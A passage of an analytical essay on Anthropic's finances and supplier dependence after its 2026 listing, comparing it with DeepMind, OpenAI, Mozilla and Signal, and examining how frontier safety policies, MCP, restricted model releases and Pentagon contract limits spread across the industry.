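If competition forced Anthropic to cut its prices by 20% and customers used Claude exactly as much as before, its quarterly revenue would fall to $13.6 billion. Compute would still cost $9.8 billion, or 72% of revenue, because the same usage requires the same number of computers. The quarterly loss would grow to about $4 billion, less a small saving on fees to cloud providers.

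A 20% price cut would probably attract more use, but usage would have to rise by 25% to restore the lost revenue (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). Anthropic might have to rent computers at short notice to handle the extra use. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term capacity that quarter, and said that such capacity costs significantly more than capacity it books years ahead.

If prices hold but customers who account for 20% of revenue leave, revenue again falls by $3.4 billion. Anthropic would need fewer computers to serve the remaining customers, but this would save little because most of its compute goes into developing future models. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, about 15% of revenue. At that rate, losing these customers would save about $0.5 billion a quarter, and only if Anthropic could stop paying for the idle machines.

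A fall in revenue could also delay outside funding when Anthropic most needs it. Google has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets, and can postpone payments if Anthropic misses them.

Anthropic could survive this for a long time. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales in November. Drawing down $4 billion a quarter, it could make that money last about 15 years. Slower growth is the more serious danger because its bills are rising. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than those commitments, with nothing left for salaries.

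Fixed bills also make caution more expensive. A developer that holds back a model for three months because of a safety problem loses the sales and still owes rent on its computers. It can use the spare ones for safety research, but that work brings in no revenue to cover the rent.

### Who bought the shares

Amazon and Google both began investing in Anthropic in 2023. By the listing in November 2026, Amazon had put in about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. In late 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

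Anthropic (2026) announced that seven companies had bought another $26.0 billion of shares alongside the public offering. They were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an investment arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Five of the seven already supplied Anthropic with chips or computing power, directly or through others.

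The Google and AMD purchases brought in less new money than they seem to. Both companies had already agreed to provide financing later if Anthropic met certain conditions, and their purchases reduced those commitments by the same $12.5 billion. But Anthropic no longer has to meet those conditions to get the money.

All seven received Class N shares, which carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unconnected buyer. Google can therefore sell its stake but can't vote it on general matters. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Amazon also holds notes that could raise its stake to 23.6% if it waived a limit on its own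 ownership. Those additional shares wouldn't carry votes either. Anthropic's founders and its trust keep control of the board.

### Power without votes

A supplier can put pressure on a customer without having a vote in how it is run. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and was then led by Lina Khan, ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google.

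FTC staff found that the developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion and the developer must spend $4 billion of it on that company's computers. That leaves only $1 billion of the investment for other suppliers. Over the next few years, the developer's engineers fit their software to the investor's machines, which makes leaving harder each year, even after the investment has been spent.

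Some of the contracts gave the cloud partner a share of the developer's revenue, consultation rights, some control over certain decisions, or exclusivity. Partners could also obtain technical and business information that other companies couldn't. FTC staff warned that such terms might make it costly for developers to change suppliers and might deprive other AI companies of compute and talent. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

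Anthropic's more recent contracts contain comparable terms. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic. When these fall due, it can recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion, but only to cover Anthropic's rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

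None of these terms lets a supplier decide what Anthropic publishes or which models it releases. The terms would matter in a crisis, when Anthropic might need a payment deferred or a condition waived and the supplier could ask for something in return. DeepMind and OpenAI have both experienced the power a backer has in such a position.

### DeepMind and Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also been interested, so the founders could bargain, and they asked for conditions as well as money. Press reports at the time said that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. The founders also said that Google had accepted a ban on military use.

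The ethics board achieved very little. Google never published a list of the board's members. In her book *Supremacy* (2024), the journalist Parmy Olson describes a single meeting, which Elon Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. By the end of that year Musk was helping to found OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which gave Google a reason not to show him its research again.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would make the company more independent and more like a non-profit. They argued that a single corporation shouldn't control such powerful technology. Under the plan, Google would have kept funding much of the work. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks and that DeepMind's managers had told staff so in April.

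Google had little reason to give DeepMind more independence. It owned DeepMind outright and was paying its bills. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year its parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could resign, but they couldn't take the company, its computers or its research with them.

DeepMind's health business had also promised to stay separate from Google. It worked with British hospitals and had appointed a panel of outside reviewers to reassure patients about how it used their records. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the team that made DeepMind's app for doctors, and the panel was to close. DeepMind said the hospitals would keep control of the records, but the outside supervision ended because it depended on a separation that Google was free to undo.

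The sale to Google gave DeepMind money and computers that it might never have found elsewhere. The 2023 merger with Google Brain also put Hassabis, a founder worried about AI's dangers, in charge of Google's main AI research. An independent DeepMind might have had less influence on Google. But Hassabis's authority depended on Google's continued approval, and the earlier attempt to make it more secure had failed.

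Anthropic is in a much stronger position than DeepMind was, because no supplier owns it. OpenAI's history is a closer comparison.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud provider. By 2023 it had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, and had a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. It had no seat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. On paper, that small group of directors had a duty to humanity and the final say. They could decide that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which Microsoft's licence would not cover.

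On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. By Monday morning its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

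The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, but they risked being left with a company that had almost no staff. Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the models, and it could now hire the staff. Nadella said in an interview during the crisis, "We are below them, above them, around them." On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

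Microsoft was only one cause of this result. The directors never explained their decision well, and many employees were loyal to Altman. Employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. But Microsoft had enough computers for the staff to continue their work, and its offer to hire all of them made their threat to resign much more credible. Without it, they would have had to find hundreds of jobs elsewhere or raise billions of dollars for a new company.

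OpenAI spent the next two years loosening the relationship. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. In January 2025 OpenAI won the right to buy computing power elsewhere, provided that Microsoft had the first chance to supply it. That summer OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, for about $3 billion fell apart. According to press reports, one obstacle was that Microsoft, which competed with Windsurf, would have gained access to Windsurf's technology through its existing licence with OpenAI.

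Microsoft's agreement also mattered when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial side into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI was in a hurry because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a promised investment by billions of dollars if the restructuring failed. In the deal of October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, worth some $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that OpenAI makes after reaching AGI. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer limit Microsoft's rights on its own.

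OpenAI also gained a good deal, because Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply compute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) estimates that OpenAI had signed about $730 billion of compute contracts by November 2026, counting some at their maximum value. Microsoft's $250 billion contract was about a third of that, and Oracle's was larger. A developer with a popular product can evidently reduce its dependence on one supplier, although OpenAI had to make large concessions to do so.

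### Several suppliers with money at stake

Anthropic has avoided OpenAI's original mistake of relying on a single cloud provider. It buys computing power from at least four large companies, and it trains and runs Claude on several kinds of chip. If Amazon treated it badly, it could move some work to Google or Microsoft, which would want the business.

Suppliers would also lose money if they harmed Anthropic. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded a gain of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, and Anthropic accounted for most of it. Amazon also expects at least $110 billion in payments for computing power, and takes a fee when its customers buy Claude. Its own Nova models are not at the frontier, so it would gain little by pushing Claude aside.

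Google's interests are more mixed. Suppose its sales staff persuade a customer to switch from Claude to Gemini, moving $100 million of yearly profit from Anthropic to Google. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it bears about $13 million of that loss and is still $87 million better off. It might also lose some fees and rent, but the shares alone give it only a weak reason to compete less hard with Claude. They protect Anthropic better against an attempt by Google to destroy it than against ordinary competition.

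Cash also protects Anthropic. Mowshowitz pointed out that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its business had brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026. A company with that much money can refuse an unreasonable demand and look for another supplier.

A developer that wants to switch suppliers still has to find one with spare computers. When every data centre is full, it can't move its work in a month, however many suppliers it has. Anthropic's $5 billion bill for short-term capacity suggests that spare computers were scarce and expensive in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's suppliers are also less independent of one another than they look. It expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further capacity that uses Google's chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. Only some of that capacity will come from Google's own data centres, but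 renting the rest from other companies does little to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google, because it still relies on Google's chips.

Several suppliers could also want the same thing without coordinating. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run AI businesses that strict regulation would affect. If all three disliked a law that Anthropic supported, having more than one supplier would do little to keep Anthropic independent.

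### What pressure would look like

So far there is no public evidence that a supplier has used its position to change Anthropic's conduct. Zinner notes that the contract terms show only what suppliers could do, not what they have done. Anthropic hasn't needed many favours because it has been growing, so the arrangement hasn't faced a hard test.

Financial pressure from a cloud provider would probably appear first in its fees. If the provider kept a growing share of each sale while its costs and services stayed the same, it would be charging for access to customers Anthropic couldn't easily reach without it. Anthropic could resolve some of the doubt about the 2026 increase by publishing the rate each provider charges and how it calculates the fee.

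It would be harder to tell whether a supplier was delaying computing power on purpose. Chips often arrive late for innocent reasons, so a delay at Anthropic would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be stronger if Google repeatedly delivered capacity late to Anthropic but on time to its own Gemini team, especially just before Anthropic released a model. Customers might also notice if a cloud provider offered new versions of Claude weeks after its own models, or recommended its own model for work that Claude does better.

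New contract terms would be a clearer sign. A supplier that gained exclusivity, a say over releases, or a licence to use Claude's weights independently would be moving towards the position Microsoft held in 2023. The best time to check for such terms would be after Anthropic missed a revenue target or asked to postpone a payment. Now that Anthropic is listed, it must disclose important contracts, but it can black out commercially sensitive parts. It has already withheld chip prices and the revenue targets attached to Google's funding.

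The most worrying change in a safety-focused developer's behavior would be one that saved its suppliers trouble and required nothing from them. Anthropic might stop supporting a law that Google opposed, or keep quiet about a dangerous flaw in Gemini that it would have published if the model had been OpenAI's. Outsiders would have trouble proving that the supplier relationship was the reason, since a company can change its mind honestly. They could compare how Anthropic treats its suppliers Google and Amazon with how it treats developers that don't supply it, such as Meta.

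## Whether influence on norms depends on market share

In September 2023 Anthropic, which earned far less than OpenAI that year, published safety rules for its own models, and most of its larger rivals later published something similar. If they did so because of Anthropic, a developer can change how its industry behaves without having many customers, and it might keep much of its influence after Google or Microsoft has taken those customers away. But the rivals may have had other reasons, and it is harder to get them to make sacrifices for safety than to publish a document.

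### How safety policies spread

A frontier safety policy is a developer's published rules for matching safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. A typical rule might require stronger filters and better security before the developer releases a model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promise the White House that they will test models before release |
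| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| October 2023 | Leading developers publish accounts of their safety practices at the British government's request, before its summit at Bletchley Park |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; four days later, 16 companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies |
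| June–July 2024 | Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, an American start-up, publish theirs |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish theirs around the time of the next summit, in Paris |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve policies by December 2025. By then, four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists six signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

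METR looked for nine elements in each of the twelve policies.

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | none |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
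| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |

Six policies contain all nine elements, including those from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, so large incumbents have adopted the whole format. The other policies most often lack thorough testing and conditions for halting development, either of which can delay a product.

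Policies that share an element can still differ considerably in strength. To judge whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether its AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another company has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing unique, but OpenAI could not make that argument because its point of comparison is fixed. Elon Musk's xAI commits itself to very little, since it describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

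### Copying, government pressure or a shared template

The timing fits the idea that at least the earliest rivals copied Anthropic. OpenAI published its policy three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that all three companies had detailed policies before the Seoul commitments. The three policies also have the same basic structure, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind faced a legal deadline.

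But governments were already asking for safety measures. Dubach (2026) points out in *Two Anthropics* that the three companies could have arrived at similar policies separately because they faced similar regulatory pressure. Government pressure explains the later adopters especially well. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their policies by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs within a few weeks of it. Anthropic's growing success would not easily explain why all three published at about the same time.

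METR offers a third explanation, that it introduced the concept in 2023. The record broadly supports this, though METR has an obvious interest in taking credit for a successful idea. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a DeepMind-led paper, proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and using the results to decide whether to train or release them. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and the research centre that METR was then part of co-wrote it. Staff at all three developers therefore knew the idea before any of the developers adopted it.

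These explanations are compatible. Most likely, outside researchers and developers' own staff worked out the design, Anthropic showed that a company could adopt it and stay in business, and governments set a date for other companies to follow. In its October 2023 guidance, the British government listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices it wanted, a name very close to that of the policy Anthropic had published a month earlier. So some of the government pressure may have come from Anthropic and METR.

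Market share had little effect in these cases. METR had no customers, and Anthropic had few. But Anthropic's models were close to the frontier, which is why the White House invited it in July 2023. A developer that lost its customers would probably still get such invitations if it kept training strong models, but probably not if it fell years behind.

### Why Adler wants a legal minimum

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in April 2025 that nobody should rely on this process, noting that Meta took 17 months to follow Anthropic with a policy of its own. He accepts that competition improves safety when customers notice a problem. For example, when ChatGPT became excessively flattering that month, Sam Altman promised to fix it quickly. But Adler argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that every company acts safely. A dangerous model from one company that ignores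 the pressure could harm everyone, so he wants the law to set minimum practices.

Seventeen months is slow for AI, though not for legislation. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Dubach suggests comparing how quickly new capabilities spread with how quickly safety practices do. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in a little over four months, about a quarter of the time Meta took to publish a safety policy. OpenAI's three months look much better by this comparison, but the slowest company matters most to Adler's argument.

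Legislators have since turned much of the template into law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the EU's code of practice of July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Developers that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it. Mistral did sign, so the law reached a company that, despite Anthropic's example, had never published the policy it promised in Seoul.

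Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to write, publish and follow a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer that broke its own policy used to risk only embarrassment, but California can now fine it up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

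Voluntary policies probably made these laws easier to pass. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed it, while Anthropic had said its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, but that bill was also much milder, and the largest developers had already published the kind of document it required.

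A law built on what companies already do is also likely to be weak. Developers in California still choose their own risk thresholds, and Google's parent company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine per violation, in less than two minutes. Jared Kaplan's figures on training suggest that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Laws can also be undone, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, the EU and state rules don't depend on how many customers Anthropic has, and they bind companies that have since loosened their voluntary policies.

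### A standard that rivals wanted

Anthropic's most widely copied idea, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), has little to do with safety. MCP, which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a set of technical rules for connecting AI models to other software, such as a calendar, a database or a company's files.

Before MCP, developers often had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI product and outside tool. Five AI products and 40 tools could need 200 connectors (5 × 40). With a common standard, each product and tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 45 implementations (5 + 40). Anybody could use the standard without paying Anthropic.

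OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in April. Microsoft began building it into Windows that year. All three were much larger than Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

Adopting MCP saved these rivals work and gave their products access to thousands of existing connectors. Refusing it would have hurt them more than Anthropic. The standard would now survive even if Anthropic went out of business, but Anthropic would have trouble using it to make rivals do something they disliked, because those rivals can change the standard through the foundation or stop using it. MCP therefore shows that incumbents will accept a smaller competitor's idea when it benefits them, but not that they will accept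 one that burdens them.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic took the more costly step of withholding a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing its "large increase in capabilities". The model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that most of the partners that joined in a later expansion maintain software on which a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

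OpenAI took a similar step a week later. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Follows Anthropic in Limiting Access to Its Cyber-Focused Model* (2026) reported that OpenAI would offer GPT-5.4-Cyber only to verified users, though apparently to more of them than Anthropic had chosen. News of the model had leaked earlier that month, and a week is little time to design a vetting scheme, so OpenAI was probably already planning some restriction. By late April both companies were working with government agencies to decide who should get access, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

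Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with looser guardrails, to vetted defenders of important infrastructure. Security tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting only the less guarded version costs a developer much less than withholding a model entirely, because it can sell the guarded version to the public and the other to approved customers.

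Anthropic soon adopted the same arrangement. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted its announced goal of eventually letting users deploy such models safely at scale, once it had better safeguards, and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off. In June, less than three months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)).

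Days after the launch, the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that on the same day, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". An executive order that month had set up officially voluntary vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release.

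Anthropic's warning helped cause these restrictions, though not in the way the race to the top predicts. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Officials who believed the warning had reason to restrict every developer's models, including Anthropic's. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable. He had found no risk in Fable that was absent from other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

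Limited first releases have nevertheless continued. In September OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model for a small group of testers (Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*), and in October Google offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected defenders first. Anthropic's two largest rivals have thus adopted a version of the practice. It is impossible to tell how much of this comes from Anthropic's example, since both companies also faced the same danger and dealt with the same government. The practice also gives them good relations with officials and large customers, and it delays sales by only weeks or months.

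### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test of its influence, because a rival would have to give up a customer to follow its example. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for national security work, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that he met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept, and that Anthropic refused on the 26th. The talks finally broke down over surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites reports that the Pentagon wanted to analyse Americans' location and web-browsing data bought from commercial suppliers.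 Anthropic wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude for this.

Trump then banned Anthropic's products across the government. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

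OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on automated high-stakes decisions. But the contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argues that its other protections matter more: its models run only in the cloud and not on weapons, it controls their safety filters, and its own cleared staff help oversee their use.

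Three days after the announcement, OpenAI published an addition on surveillance. It bars the department from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. Its wording is close to the promise Anthropic had wanted. The public fight over Anthropic may have helped OpenAI get it, since OpenAI was heavily criticized that weekend for accepting weaker terms. OpenAI also asked the government to offer the same terms to every developer and opposed the action against Anthropic.

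Outsiders can't tell how much these promises are worth. The Intercept (2026) observed that OpenAI had offered no proof. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts expert quoted in Transformer, asked which clause would take precedence if OpenAI's filters blocked something lawful. The published parts of the contract don't specify this. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for surveillance that the department describes as incidental.

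On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google's deal reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose" (Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*, carrying a Reuters story). Warren complained that the department had not disclosed the contracts' limits, and cited reports that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give in. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud suppliers, did not join it in refusing.

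The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Huamani, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

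On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

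Anthropic's refusal made other companies say publicly where they stood, and OpenAI's surveillance clause may be a gain. But no large developer is known to have turned down the work, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with models under looser terms. Anthropic already had a large share of business spending on AI models, but this gave it little power over a buyer with other good options. If Claude had been the only model capable of the work, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's limits or go without. Such influence depends on a long technical lead, which nobody had in 2026.

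### Mozilla and Signal

Two organisations outside AI have tried to change much larger competitors for the public's benefit, and both have done so long enough to show what influence an organisation can keep with a small market share.

Mozilla, a non-profit, grew out of Netscape's decision to publish its browser's code. Its browser, Firefox, reached about 30% of worldwide use around 2009, but has since fallen to 2% or 3% as users moved to Google's Chrome and to phones, where Apple and Google supply the default browsers. Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. In 2025 Mozilla's finance chief testified that Firefox brought in about 90% of the organisation's revenue, and that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from Google.

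Mozilla still has a formal say in how the web works. Alongside Apple, Google and Microsoft, it oversees the group that maintains HTML, the language of web pages. It also makes one of only three major browser engines, the software that turns code into a page, and new HTML features normally need support from at least two engine makers. Its good ideas have also continued to spread. In 2013 Mozilla released asm.js, a way to run demanding programs such as games at high speed inside a browser. It worked unchanged in rival browsers, though more slowly. Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple developed the idea into a shared standard, WebAssembly. All their browsers supported it by the end of 2017, and Google dropped its own competing technology.

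Mozilla had much less success when it tried to refuse a feature. It opposed building copy protection for films into the web, but Google, Microsoft and Netflix went ahead. In 2014 Mozilla gave in, explaining that Firefox users would otherwise have to switch browsers to watch films. A browser with 80% of users might have forced Netflix to find another way, but Firefox would mostly have driven away its own users by holding out.

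Mozilla has criticised Google while depending on its money, and since 2019 Firefox has blocked many of the tracking cookies that online advertising relies on. But when the government asked Judge Mehta to ban Google's payments for default positions, Mozilla argued against the ban. It had an honest reason, since it might not have survived without the money, though its position also suited Google.

Signal's messaging app has always been small, and now has tens of millions of users, compared with more than three billion for Meta's WhatsApp. A handful of people designed its encryption method, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. They published the design and helped WhatsApp add it. By April 2016, WhatsApp was using it for every message among its billion users. Google and Microsoft later used it in some of their messaging products.

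WhatsApp had little to lose by adopting Signal's encryption. It did not make money by reading messages, its founders cared about privacy, and encryption protected it from hackers and from government demands for users' conversations. But it did not adopt Signal's practice of keeping almost no information about its users. When a grand jury demanded a user's records in 2016, Signal could supply only the date the account was created and the date it last connected. That August, four months after completing its encryption, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and some data about their activity with Facebook, which could use this information for advertising.

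Signal is an encouraging example for a developer with few customers, but a safety-focused AI developer can't stay as small as Signal if its research needs frontier models. People also remember Signal partly because it succeeded, while many small groups have published good security tools that no large company adopted.

### Ideas that pay and restraints that cost

Encryption, WebAssembly and MCP spread because the companies that adopted them gained something. An inventor's market share matters little here, since a rival can judge the idea for itself. But a company that adopts a restraint, such as refusing a contract or collecting less data, gives something up, and the loss can grow as more companies join in.

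Suppose five developers compete for a $1 billion military contract that all five dislike. If each has an equal chance of winning, bidding is worth about $200 million to each of them. Once four have refused, the fifth can have the whole $1 billion, which makes it five times as profitable to ignore their example. A technical standard creates the opposite incentive, because each company that joins makes the standard more useful to the rest.

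Publishing a safety policy takes little work and pleases governments, customers and recruits, so the practice spreads easily. But stopping development when a test goes badly is expensive, and the rivals that carry on benefit most. A developer that loses its market share can still invent cheaper safeguards for others to use, but it will no longer be an example of a company that accepted an expensive restraint and prospered.

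The law can make up for this, as an earlier campaign by Mozilla shows. In 2011 Firefox became the first browser to offer Do Not Track, a signal asking websites not to follow a user around the web. Every major browser soon copied it, since sending the signal cost almost nothing. Most websites ignored it because obeying would have cost them advertising income. Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

In 2020 Mozilla and several other organisations backed a similar signal called Global Privacy Control. California's privacy law requires businesses to treat it as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022, when Firefox had about 3% of browser use, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of, among other things, ignoring the signal. From January 2027 California will require every browser, including Chrome, to offer users such a signal.

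## Whether commercial pressure changes safety-focused developers

Laws like California's bind a developer whether or not it cares about safety. A developer's voluntary influence is valuable only if the company keeps its original goals, which success can change as well as failure. A company with shareholders, large bills and impatient customers may keep its market but become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Critics accuse all three safety-focused developers of drifting in this way. Much of the evidence is in how each company rewrote its early promises.

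### Anthropic's promise to pause

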